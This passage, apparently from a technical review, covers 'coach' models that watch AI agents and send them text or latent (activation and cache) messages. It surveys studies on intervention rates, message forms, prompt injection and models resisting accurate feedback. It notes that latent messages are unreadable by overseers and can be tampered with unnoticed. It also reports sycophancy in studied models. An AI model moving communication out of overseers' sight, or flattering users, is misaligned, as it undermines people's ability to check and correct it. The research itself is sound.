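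The paper's counts of recoveries and disruptions on the other two tests are harder to use. For GLM-4.7, the paper reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which should have produced a clear gain, but none of the four versions beat GLM-4.7 alone. So the measured success rates are a safer guide than values of r and d calculated from those counts.

#### Ablations and the limit of perfect prediction

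The researchers also changed parts of the system one at a time, mostly using HotPotQA:

- **A larger critic.** A critic with 14 billion parameters, 23 times the size, reached an AUROC of 0.93 at best. More varied training data might have helped more than size.
- **A different threshold.** They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B. The best, 0.7, gave 54% success, against 57% without the critic.
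- **No message.** Leaving out the warning text helped Qwen-3-8B slightly under append but hurt GLM-4.7.
- **Simple rules.** Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, close to the critic's 51% at the usual threshold. Intervening only after step 5 gave 53%. On ALFWorld, however, late rollback gave 4.3%, below the 5.8% without any intervention, so waiting is not always better.

Finally, they estimated the gain from rollback if the system could predict failure perfectly and intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. This removes all disruptions, so d is zero and the gain is p·r. On HotPotQA, the estimated gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice in full and keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. That requires a perfect judge, but it avoids disturbing a run in progress.

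Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the task model's ability to absorb corrections, not the critic's accuracy. They are right about the possible gains but understate the value of accuracy in preventing harm. For MiniMax, perfect prediction would have turned a loss of about 26 points into a gain of 4. The critic was also less accurate in practice than its AUROC suggests. In one round of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen-3-8B failed only 42 alone. At least 36 tasks that needed no help therefore got three or more interventions each.

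### Would better advice change the result?

These warnings came from a very small critic and told the task model only that something might be wrong, not what. A coach that names the time zone setting gives the agent something to check, which could raise r. It could also lower d if the agent rejects advice that does not fit the facts.

The paper tests richer messages once, using messages the task model generated itself. Compared with the standard warning, they raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone. They lowered MiniMax's success from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the template printed in the paper consists mainly of a probability of failure and a request for a different approach, so this was a weak test of specific advice.

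Polezhaev and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter critic to write an analysis and advice, rewarding it when the task model went on to succeed. On ALFWorld, the critic raised the success rate of a task model of the same size from 23.8% to 49.7%. With the same critic before this training, the rate was 20.2%, so advice in full sentences was not enough by itself. The task model asked for the advice in these tests, up to three times per task, so the same advice might help less if it came as an interruption.

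Better advice may also help where the task model already does well. In a small test of airline customer service, one of the trained critics raised a stronger task model's success rate from 74.4% to 78.1%. Advice from Kimi K3, a much larger model without this training, lowered it to 62.5%.

Specific content seems to matter in coding too. *RIPPLE* (2026) restarted coding agents from the same points with different critiques in their context. A critique with a diagnosis and a direction raised recovery by 23.1 points compared with no critique, while a generic one of the same length raised it by 2.2. A critique with the wrong direction lowered recovery by 14.2 points. The agents wrote these critiques themselves, so the result applies to a separate coach only by analogy.

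A specific message may also cause fewer false alarms. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that identified the fault in an agent's tool call had a false-block rate of 2.9% on familiar tasks, compared with 9.4% for a critic that gave a generic warning. The difference was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, at 13.2% compared with 15.9%.

### Waiting for the agent to correct itself

A coach doesn't need to give advice, even good advice, if the agent is about to find the mistake itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without outside help, typically within two or three steps. They corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors, compared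 with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a coach may need to wait more often as task models improve.

It is hard to predict which errors an agent will fail to fix. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that reads the task and up to five recent steps, and it still missed between 25% and 41% of these errors. They tested no interventions, so the study doesn't show that waiting improves results. In *RIPPLE*, however, delaying the critique lowered recovery by 16.9 points.

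How long the coach waits should therefore depend on what the agent might do in the meantime. In the date example, one more edit to the parser does little damage, because the agent can undo it. The coach should speak sooner if the agent is about to add a day to every date and send the change to the live booking system.

A coach may be unable to fix an error even if the error lasts. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two questions, whether an error lasts and whether an intervention fixes it, by running ALFWorld tasks twice from the same point, with and without an intervention. The intervention was a fresh look at the game's current state, which is simpler than advice. When the agent already had correct information, the fresh look rescued 2 of the 13 tasks that failed without it and spoiled 6 of the 93 that succeeded without it. At these rates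 of rescue (r = 0.15) and disruption (d = 0.065), rescues would outnumber disruptions only if the agent failed more than about 30% of the time, and it failed 12% of the time. When the agent had been shown an outdated view, the fresh look rescued 17 tasks and spoiled 10.

The researchers then trained a simple policy to estimate the chance of success with and without the fresh look. In 300 new runs, it rescued 11 and disrupted 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%, and never intervened when the agent's information was correct. A policy that only checked for signs of faulty information, and intervened about as often, gained 2.0 points. The difference between the policies could be due to chance, but the first policy's approach suits coaching, because a coach has to predict whether its message will help as well as whether something is wrong.

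### Silence as a choice

A language model asked to comment on a transcript will nearly always do so. *MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies this tendency in tutoring. It defines eleven moves for a coach helping a student with mathematics, such as asking about the goal, checking for contradictions or suggesting another strategy. One move is to say nothing, so that the student can keep working.

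In one study, researchers used a language model to generate 1,015 conversations, labelled the right move at each turn, and asked nine other models to choose it. The best model chose correctly in 43.2% of turns on the easiest set of problems. Silence was the right move in 41.7% of turns overall, but the larger models chose it in only 4.2%, even though they were told that it should make up about 35–50% of the coach's turns. A model that reasoned before answering did better, but still spoke in 71% of the turns where it should have stayed silent.

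The researchers set the 35–50% range when they generated the conversations, so the right amount of silence in this test is partly a design decision. Tutors also stay silent because students learn by struggling with a problem. A coach usually lacks this reason, since a task model's weights normally stay the same during a task. It stays silent to avoid disruption and save computation, so its best rate of silence could be much higher or lower than a tutor's.

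Even so, a coach built by prompting a general-purpose model may speak too often. The default for the coach in Zhuo and Liu's pipeline was to do nothing, yet it repeatedly rejected the agent's conclusions. Developers can make silence easier by giving the coach an explicit option to send no message and by requiring it to name the evidence for speaking. ARIA goes further and stays silent unless its training has shown that speaking is worth more in that situation. Under such a rule, the coach in the date example would say nothing after the first failed rewrite and ask about the time zone after the second identical failure.

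## Choosing the form of the message

The coach's message has to be in a form that the task model can use. Most coaches send text, but a model can also send some of the numbers it computes internally. Researchers call this a latent message.

The table gives five text versions of the same point for the date example. They differ most in what the agent can check before it acts.

| Form | Message | What the agent can check |
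|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | "The current approach may be failing. Reconsider it." | Nothing specific |
| Question | "Which time zone does the test use?" | The test's settings |
| Located error | "The test's settings use New York time, but the expected date is in UTC." | Whether the settings contain that line, and whether it explains the failure |
| Plan | "Restore the original parser, set the test to UTC and run all the tests." | Whether the tests pass, after carrying out the plan |
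| Structured record | A claim with its evidence, a confidence level and a suggested check | Each piece of evidence, and the claim itself |

A bare warning is the easiest message to produce, because the coach only has to suspect a problem. But the agent cannot tell a false alarm from a correct one. The critic in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments sent warnings of this kind, and they mostly lowered success.

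A coach's question can reveal very little or nearly the whole answer. Asking what evidence points to the parser reveals almost nothing about the cause. If the coach asks which time zone the test uses, the agent only has to open the settings and work out the effect on the date. If the time zone isn't the cause, the agent loses the time it takes to read one file.

The agent can confirm an error even faster when the message includes its location. It can find the New York setting in one step and see that it explains the wrong date.

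A plan saves the agent the most thought, but it can leave out the diagnosis. The agent learns whether the plan was good only by following it. Even a passing test is weak evidence, because adding a day to every date would also make the test pass. If the first step has an unexpected result, the agent may not know which remaining steps still make sense.

### The structured record

A structured record separates the coach's conclusion from its reasons. In the date example it could read:

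- Claim: The test fails because of its time zone. The parser is correct.
- Evidence: The settings file sets the time zone to New York. Two different versions of the parser produced the same failure.
- Confidence: 90%.
- Suggested check: Restore the original parser, set the test to UTC and run it. If it still returns 28 February, the claim is wrong.

The suggested check is probably the most useful field, because it can show that the coach is wrong. It also distinguishes between the two explanations, since a pass with the original parser restored cannot be the result of a change to the parser.

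Ordinary software can check some of the evidence before the agent reads it. If the coach has to quote the line from the settings file, a program can search the transcript for that line and reject the record if the line is missing. This catches invented evidence, though not a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence.

The agent cannot tell from a single message whether the stated confidence level is accurate, but a developer can check by collecting many records and counting how often the claims marked 90% were right.

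The record above takes roughly 90 tokens, compared with about ten for the question. A coach that must fill in every field may also make something up when it has no evidence. The developer should therefore let the coach leave fields empty, and could have software turn a claim without evidence into a question.

In *RIPPLE*, a diagnosis with a direction helped far more than a generic critique, which is a reason to include both a claim and a next step. This result does not show that separate fields work better than a paragraph with the same content.

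### Questions compared with corrections

The original sketch has the coach ask questions so that the task model re-examines its own reasoning. The closest experiments concern users, not coaches. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of users' inputs and found that models were much more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and first-person wording increased it further.

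Rephrasing statements as questions reduced models' bias towards agreement by 24%, according to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*. The tests covered 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

A task model may respond to a coach's confident statement in the same way. If so, it would tend to accept that the time zone is wrong whether or not this is true, but would examine the idea more closely if the coach asked about it. Questions could lead the task model to dismiss more bad advice, which would lower the disruption rate, but also more good advice, which would lower the recovery rate. A coach that is nearly always right might therefore do better with plain statements.

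Telling the task model to resist pressure does not work reliably. In the tests in *SWAY* (2026), an instruction not to be sycophantic left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse in some models. Prompts that made the model reason about how it would answer if the premise were different worked better. They brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, although Claude Haiku sometimes overcorrected and leaned against the user's view.

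These experiments do not settle whether a coach should ask or correct. A direct test would keep the information the same in both forms, because otherwise a question that hints at the answer could beat a vague correction just by containing more information. In half of the runs, the coach could ask whether the New York setting explains the failure, and in the other half it could state that it does. The test would also need runs in which the time zone is irrelevant, to count how often each form causes disruptions.

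### How models coach people

When models choose the form themselves, they mostly give orders. *DIGITAL COACH* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded 72 sessions in which human experts taught beginners to use programs such as Excel and Blender. For 18 of them, it then had six models write a remark at each point where the expert had spoken.

Direct instructions made up more than 45% of every model's remarks, compared with 30% of the experts'. Explanations made up less than 12%, compared with 20%. The models also asked for information less often than the experts, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro under one of the prompts. GPT-5.4 only instructed, confirmed and explained, and never asked learners to reflect or explore.

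Giving the models a list of coaching methods with examples and asking them to choose the best one hardly changed the mix of methods they used. Telling a model which method the expert had used worked better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this raised the similarity between its remarks and the experts' from 30.6 to 41.4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Some rise was likely because naming the method gives away part of the answer, but human judges also preferred these remarks to the ones Gemini wrote without guidance.

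Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack the capability and probably need training. The second result suggests that the models are mainly weak at choosing a method, since they write better remarks when someone else chooses it. A developer could therefore set the form in advance, for example by requiring a diagnosis before any instruction.

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash coach ten learners live. These learners' scores on matched tasks rose by 31.7 percentage points on average, compared with 54.8 points for learners with human coaches. The form of the messages was only one difference between the groups. Human coaches could draw on the learner's screen, while the model could not. The model also offered unprompted instructions every 20 seconds.

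Learners gained more in sessions with a larger share of diagnosis (a correlation of 0.69) and less in sessions with more direct instruction (−0.48). However, this analysis pooled human and model sessions. Human coaches diagnosed more and got better results, possibly for other reasons, so the correlations may partly reflect the difference between people and models.

Many of the failures had little to do with the form of the message. Of 294 breakdowns, 122 came from misreading the screen and 93 from repeating an instruction that was not working. One learner repeatedly received an instruction to click a button that did not exist, and rewording it as a question would not have helped.

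Unlike a learner, a task model usually doesn't have to manage alone next time, so a direct instruction succeeds if it solves the current problem. Even the human experts used direct instruction more than any other method, often right after an explanation or a diagnosis. That order would suit a coach too, because it lets the task model compare the instruction with the reason for it.

### Feedback from an exact checker

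For some tasks, a program can determine exactly what is wrong with an answer. SOFAI-LM, a version of the SOFAI framework for language models, builds its messages from such a program's output. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on graph colouring. The model must colour each point in a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can be hard, but a program can check one by looking at each connection.

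The task model, Granite 3.3 8B, proposes a colouring. If the checker finds clashes, the system lists them and the model tries again, up to 15 times. If it still fails, a slower reasoning model takes over.

On networks of 25 points, the system solved 42% of problems, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 8B solved 2% on its own. In a second test, the models had to repair faulty programs, and the checker returned a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The system repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model on its own.

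These results show the value of the whole loop, which gave the system many attempts and a perfect check on each one, while the reasoning model worked alone. The researchers did not report how well the loop does if the message only marks the answer as wrong, so it is unclear how much the extra detail in the messages contributed.

In the paper's comparison of two layouts, a list with one clash per line led to more solutions in less time than a single line covering all the clashes. The paper describes the content as identical, but in its printed samples only the list names the colour that the clashing points share. The gain may therefore come from the layout, the extra detail or both.

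The message can also include a small worked example. In the paper's illustration, points h, i and j are all connected to each other and all have colour 3, so the system shows a separate solution for just these three, using colours 1, 2 and 3. In one continuation, the model copies these colours exactly but gives two other connected points the same colour. The example resolves the conflict it covers but doesn't prevent conflicts elsewhere in the network.

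The message in the same illustration lists three clashes but misses a fourth, between f and i, which is visible in the printed colours. A model that fixed only the listed clashes could still fail, so developers should test the code that writes the message as well as the checker.

Khandelwal and colleagues also varied what the reasoning model received when it took over. It did best on graph colouring when given only the original problem, but did better on program repair when given the earlier failed attempts. They suggest that failed attempts help when the solution needs a local fix and hinder when the whole solution may have to change. A coach faces a similar choice about whether to quote the agent's failed work.

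An exact checker would not be enough in the date example, because the test itself has the wrong setting. The agent would return to the parser after every attempt because of the checker's feedback. The coach has to verify the checker itself, using evidence from another source.

### How a message can bypass words

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the token's activation, a long list of numbers. The model uses the latest token's final activation to choose the next token, which discards much of the information in that activation. For example, a coach's activations might represent both the time zone and an error in the expected date as possible causes, with the time zone more likely, but its text may mention only the time zone.

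Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier ones to determine how much to draw from each, then combines their values in those proportions. The model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It has access to earlier text only through this cache, so software that changes the cache changes what the model has, in effect, read.

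The experiments below tested latent messages between models that were answering questions or playing simple games. None involved a coach watching an agent at work.

### Transferring a single activation

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had one model pass an activation to another. In their main tests, the method had four steps:

1. The sending model processes its prompt as far as layer 26.
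2. The receiving model processes its own prompt as far as layer 26.
3. Software replaces the receiver's activation for the last token of its prompt with the sender's.
4. The receiver completes its remaining layers and writes its answer as usual.

Replacement worked better in the paper's games than adding or averaging the two activations. In one game, the sender read that a person was at a landmark, such as the Acropolis, and the receiver had to name the country. With two copies of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the receiver was right 2% of the time without a message, 77% with a text message and 83% with an activation. A single model that read both prompts was right 86% of the time, so the activation transferred nearly all the useful information.

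They then used LLaMA 3.2 3B as the sender and LLaMA 3.1 8B as the receiver on seven question sets, with 100 questions from each. They compared transferring activations with a text debate, in which each model answered, read the other's answer and revised its own. Transferring activations did better on five sets and equally well on one. Its largest relative gain was 27%, in formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. It used less than a quarter of the computation that the debate did.

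The debate scored higher on school mathematics, at 75% compared with 64%, possibly because one activation cannot replace a written argument with several steps. Some of the other results also need caution, because the smaller model alone scored 0% on law and 11% on college biology, both multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score higher. Many of its errors were probably failures to answer in the expected format, so part of the gain from communication could be better formatting.

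### Merging two caches

Cache-to-Cache, the method of Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, transfers information about every token. It first needs a translator, a small network trained for one particular pair of models, because different models store information in different ways. The two models themselves stay unchanged. A transfer then has four steps:

1. Both models read the same text and build their own caches.
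2. Software matches the tokens, which the models may divide differently, and pairs the layers, starting from the last.
3. For each pair of layers, the translator reads both caches and computes an adjustment. A learned switch can turn the adjustment off for a layer where it does not help.
4. The system adds the adjustments to the receiver's cache, and the receiver writes the answer.

If Rₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer and F is the translator, then

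new cache = Rₙ + F(Rₙ, Sₘ)

Accuracy is much higher when the receiver's own cache, Rₙ, is kept in the sum. Replacing Rₙ with a translation of the sender's cache gave an average accuracy of 20.7%. Combining the two caches and adding the result to Rₙ gave 44.9%, and including the switches raised this to 47.9%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. The sender was Qwen2.5-0.5B in the text and merged columns and Qwen3-0.6B in the last column.

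| Test | Receiver alone | Text message | Merged caches | Merged, same model twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 39.2 | 44.0 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 41.0 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| C-Eval (knowledge in Chinese) | 32.0 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 40.3 |

Merging the caches scored higher than sending text on all four tests, by an average of 5.4 points. It was also faster. On MMLU-Redux, an answer took 445 milliseconds with merged caches and 1,596 with a text message. Writing a message of 80 tokens on average took 1,312 milliseconds, while merging the caches took 90.

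The last column shows that merging still beat text by 3.8 points on average with no second model. Using a different sender added only another 1.5 points. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from the translator, which had 478 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 examples, while the text method had no extra training. The results do not establish that the sender had much information that text could not convey.

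The models in this test were also tiny by current standards. Fu and colleagues tried senders and receivers of up to 14 billion parameters and found smaller relative gains for larger receivers. They also report that a sender's misreading can mislead the receiver. A much weaker sender can harm a stronger receiver through either text or caches, which is a concern when a small coach guides a large task model.

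### Newer methods

Cache-to-Cache assumes that both models have read the same text, but a coach usually has its own instructions and may have read files that the task model has not. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) instead trains a translator to send a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the models had different contexts, this method raised exact matches with the correct answer by 23% and was 8.5 times faster than text. When the contexts were the same, a 13-megabyte version of its translator could be more accurate than Cache-to-Cache's 956-megabyte one.

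Two copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, without a trained translator (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026), while different models generally need some form of alignment. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's instructions and renumbers the positions so that the receiver can treat everything as one continuous text. Using two copies of the same model is convenient, but their errors are more likely to be correlated than those of two different models.

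*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) takes a weighted average of the models' caches, which avoids training even when the models differ in size. Accuracy was up to 8.6 points higher than with the receiving model alone, and the answer's first token appeared up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Both figures are the best results across several tests, so typical gains were smaller.

*Draft-KV* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a receiver may not use all the information in a latent message. Before training on tasks, it trains the messages so that the original text can be reconstructed from them. A developer might inspect a coach's message by reconstructing its text, but the reconstruction could still miss something that influenced the task model.

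### Whether a coach should use latent messages

Agents in deployed systems still communicate only in natural language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). There are good reasons to keep using natural language for coaching.

A latent message saves less time than one would expect from the speed figures, because the coach still has to read the transcript. It removes only the time the coach spends writing and the time the task model spends reading the result. Saving a second or two matters if the coach comments on every step, but hardly matters if it comments once an hour.

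The developer also needs access to the internals of both models, which online services rarely provide. If a method needs a trained translator, the developer may have to train a new one whenever either model changes.

The most serious problem with latent messages is that nobody can read them. If the agent abandons a correct diagnosis after a text message, the developer can look up what the coach wrote, but after a latent message the log contains only numbers. Ramesh and Li argue that sending more information means losing some readability, and suggest interpreting an activation by the beliefs it produces in the model that receives it. That could help with research, but monitoring every message this way would be slow.

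The task model also has difficulty judging how far to trust a message sent through its cache. Text from the coach can include a source label, a confidence level and a suggested check, but a cache adjustment changes how the task model represents its own context, without any label. Ramesh and Li point out that activations contain information about the sender's confidence, but the task model has no explicit figure to compare with the coach's record. It may not be able to treat the message as advice, which makes calibrated trust much harder.

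Latent messages also need protection from tampering, because a person reviewing them would not notice a change. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to protect a cache as it passes between models. A watermark can show that nobody altered the message in transit, but it cannot show that the coach's advice is correct.

Text is therefore the better default, particularly for advice that could lead to an action with serious consequences. Latent messages are more promising for frequent, low-risk hints between models that one developer controls. The table compares the formats on that basis but leaves out the compute needed to read the transcript.

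| Format | Content | Cost of the message | Readable by people | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | A possible problem | A few tokens | Yes | Text input |
| Question | A place to look or a point to reconsider | Tens of tokens | Yes | Text input |
| Located error | The fault and its location | Tens of tokens, after a diagnosis | Yes | Text input |
| Plan | Steps to carry out | Tens to hundreds of tokens | Yes, but the reasons may be missing | Text input |
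| Structured record | Claim, evidence, confidence and check | About 100 tokens or more | Yes, and software can check parts of it | Text input |
| Single activation | Numbers for one token at one layer | Part of one pass through the coach | No | Internals of both models |
| Merged caches | Adjustments across many tokens and layers | A fast merge, often after training a translator | No | Internals of both models |
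| Joined caches | The coach's stored keys and values | No translator, but a longer cache to process | No | Internals of two copies of the same model |

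## How the task model reads the message

The same advice can affect a task model differently depending on where the coach puts it. Software that runs a language model divides the context into labelled parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, a user turn holds a request from the person the model is working for, and a tool result holds whatever a program returned. The rest is the model's own writing, including its reasoning trace. Developers train models to follow instructions in the system prompt and user turns, and to be wary of instructions in tool results.

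A coach's message can go into any of these parts. For example, Anthropic's advisor answers a tool call, and Zhuo and Liu's coach attached its hints to tool results. Suppose the coach in the date example sends "Set the test's time zone to UTC."

| Position | How the agent is likely to read it | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | As a standing order from the developer | It changes the setting, perhaps in other tests too |
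| User turn | As a request from the user | It changes the setting in this test |
| Tool result | As evidence from a source that could be wrong | It opens the settings and compares them with the expected date |
| Reasoning trace | As its own conclusion | It continues from there, with no reason to check |

The table gives predictions based on how developers train models, not measurements. The differences matter most when the advice is wrong. For example, the test may use New York time on purpose, to check what customers there see, and the mistake may be in the expected date. An agent that takes the message as an order would then spoil a useful test, while one that takes it as evidence might notice that the advice is wrong.

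### Rules for text from other AI systems

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat each kind of text. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a developer or user explicitly grants it, so by default a model should treat any instructions in them as information.

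Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the developers who build on it) and users. It should treat instructions from anyone else, including other AI agents, as information, and judge how reliable the source is. An AI system can also be an operator or a user, because these roles depend on its place in the conversation, not on whether it is human. Claude should therefore give a coach model a user's authority if it writes in the user turn, but treat its advice as information if it replies through a tool.

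The main reason for this caution is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. A coach's order in a tool result can look very similar, so the agent might ignore it as a suspected attack. The agent might also miss the order among 300 lines of test output.

The developer can reduce this risk by explaining in the system prompt that messages with a certain label come from a coach, which has read the transcript but can be mistaken. A message also looks less like an attack if it states a fact, such as "The settings file uses New York time", instead of giving an order.

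### Correct feedback that changes nothing

An agent can recognise a message as advice and still not benefit from it. False alarms made this hard to measure in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, removed most of that problem by giving the feedback writer the correct answer. Their experiment has three steps:

1. The task model answers a question.
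2. If the answer is wrong, the feedback writer reads the attempt, the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution. It explains the mistake without giving the answer away, and software masks the answer if it slips through.
3. The task model tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt. It can retry up to ten times.

The feedback starts only after a wrong answer, so it cannot disrupt a correct one. The tests covered five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions.

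The study also compared three levels of feedback with the three Llama models. The first stated only that the answer was wrong. In the second, the task model saw the correct answer and analysed its own mistake. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the analysis. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with the third level, 26.7 percentage points more than with the first. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

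Even with the best feedback, the models scored below what they could have achieved. Jiang and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each test, the score a model would get if it used all the sound feedback it received. After ten retries, the best models were still 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME, or roughly five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

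The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never corrected on four of the tests. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not incorporate it. Resistance accounted for all of the uncorrected errors on AIME. On GPQA, it accounted for all of them without extended reasoning and 85.7% with it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. Some of these percentages are based on very few errors, and 85.7% could be six out of seven.

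#### What counts as resistance

"Resistance" covers both models that refuse to listen to feedback and models that try to use it and fail. GPQA's format helps to separate the two. Each question has four options, so a model that has tried three and learned that each was wrong can pick the fourth without knowing the science. Models that still fail after ten retries are not using the information they have. Jiang and colleagues observed that models on multiple-choice tests often kept returning to the same one or two options.

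Elimination is impractical on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model can fully accept the feedback and still be unable to solve the problem. Inability is even more likely to explain the failures on another test, in which models multiplied five-digit numbers in base 16. No model scored above 20%, although the feedback could include every intermediate product and leave out only the final sum. The feedback was also less reliable on this test, which partly explains the low scores.

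One of the paper's examples of resistance to feedback may instead reflect a wrong answer key. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, and answered wheat. It then received feedback to look for an earlier cereal, with no supporting evidence, and answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so there was good reason to keep that answer.

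In another example, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, but Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the points nearest the centre form a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the boundaries of this region are generally slanted. Scout agreed and restated the explanation correctly, but then answered 1/4 again.

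When asked whether they understood the feedback, models said yes in more than 95% of replies, and they expressed willingness to update in more than 96%. A coach therefore learns very little from a task model's agreement and should look at what the model does next.

#### Explanations that Jiang and colleagues tested

They found no support for several obvious explanations:

- **Difficulty.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although six digits are harder.
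- **Familiarity.** The popularity of a topic, measured by page views on Wikipedia, had no consistent relationship with improvement.
- **Particular questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only two defeated all three.
- **Layout.** Presenting the history as a dialogue instead of a single prompt made little difference.

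The last test does not settle whether position matters. Its dialogue version labelled the task model's attempts as the user's and the feedback as the assistant's, the reverse of what one would expect. Neither version put the feedback in a system prompt or a tool result.

They favour confidence as the explanation. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by final answer and calculated the entropy across the groups. This semantic entropy is low when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Models corrected almost none of their errors when entropy was low, but 40–80% when it was high.

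This is partly circular, because the researchers took the samples after the model had read the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 49 times out of 50 at that point has already failed to use the feedback, whatever the reason. Another measure in the paper, based on the probability the model assigned to its first answer, predicted improvement poorly. So it is uncertain whether a developer could use confidence to predict which advice an agent will ignore.

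Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop models from repeating themselves. For each retry, they generated 25 answers and discarded any the model had already given. This helped on all four tests where they tried it, though the models still fell short of the ceiling. A coach could use a similar rule and ask the agent in the date example for an explanation that does not involve the parser.

### Feedback on a planted mistake

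*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) found that models used feedback much more successfully. The study started with good responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. A model then wrote four faulty versions of each response, each with one mistake of a different kind, for a total of 2,000. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Two task models revised each faulty response, once with feedback that explained how to fix it and once without feedback.

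Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the mistakes with feedback and 86.3% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures in the paper's text are 77.9% and 42.7%. Gemini failed to fix 274 responses alone but fixed 205 of them with feedback, a recovery rate of about 75%. The disruption rate, the share of responses it fixed alone but not with feedback, was only about 1%.

The researchers also compared levels of feedback on a smaller sample. The table shows the percentage of mistakes fixed.

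| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Just telling Qwen3-8B that there was a problem improved its score by about ten points. Warnings without further detail had hurt the same model in Vasudev and colleagues' question-answering tests, but here the warning was almost always true because nearly every response contained a mistake.

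These results do not contradict *Feedback Friction*, because the tasks here were much easier. A planted mistake is a small fault in an otherwise sound response, and Gemini could usually find it unaided. *Feedback Friction* gave feedback only on questions the model had already got wrong. Its feedback also had to hide the answer, whereas the fullest feedback here could state the correction.

The task models were also revising responses written by OpenAI's o3, so neither had faulty reasoning of its own to defend, unlike an agent that has rewritten the parser three times. Gemini had another advantage, because it was also the model that had planted the mistakes.

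Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations between people and chatbots. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. A judge model decided what counted as resolved. Its decisions matched human ones well for the planted mistakes (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81) but poorly for the real conversations (0.24), so the results for the real conversations are much less certain.

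The study may also explain why earlier research found user feedback unhelpful. A judge comparing two complete responses often missed the correction. For planted mistakes that Gemini fixed only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected response in just 54.6% of cases. In the real conversations, it did so in 34%. The judge tended to favor changes of style, so a developer who relies on this kind of comparison could discard a coach whose advice works.

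### Text inside the reasoning trace

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, studied what happens when outside text appears in the middle of a model's reasoning. They devised two tests, one with misleading text and one with helpful text, and ran them on 15 open-weight models.

#### The recoverability test

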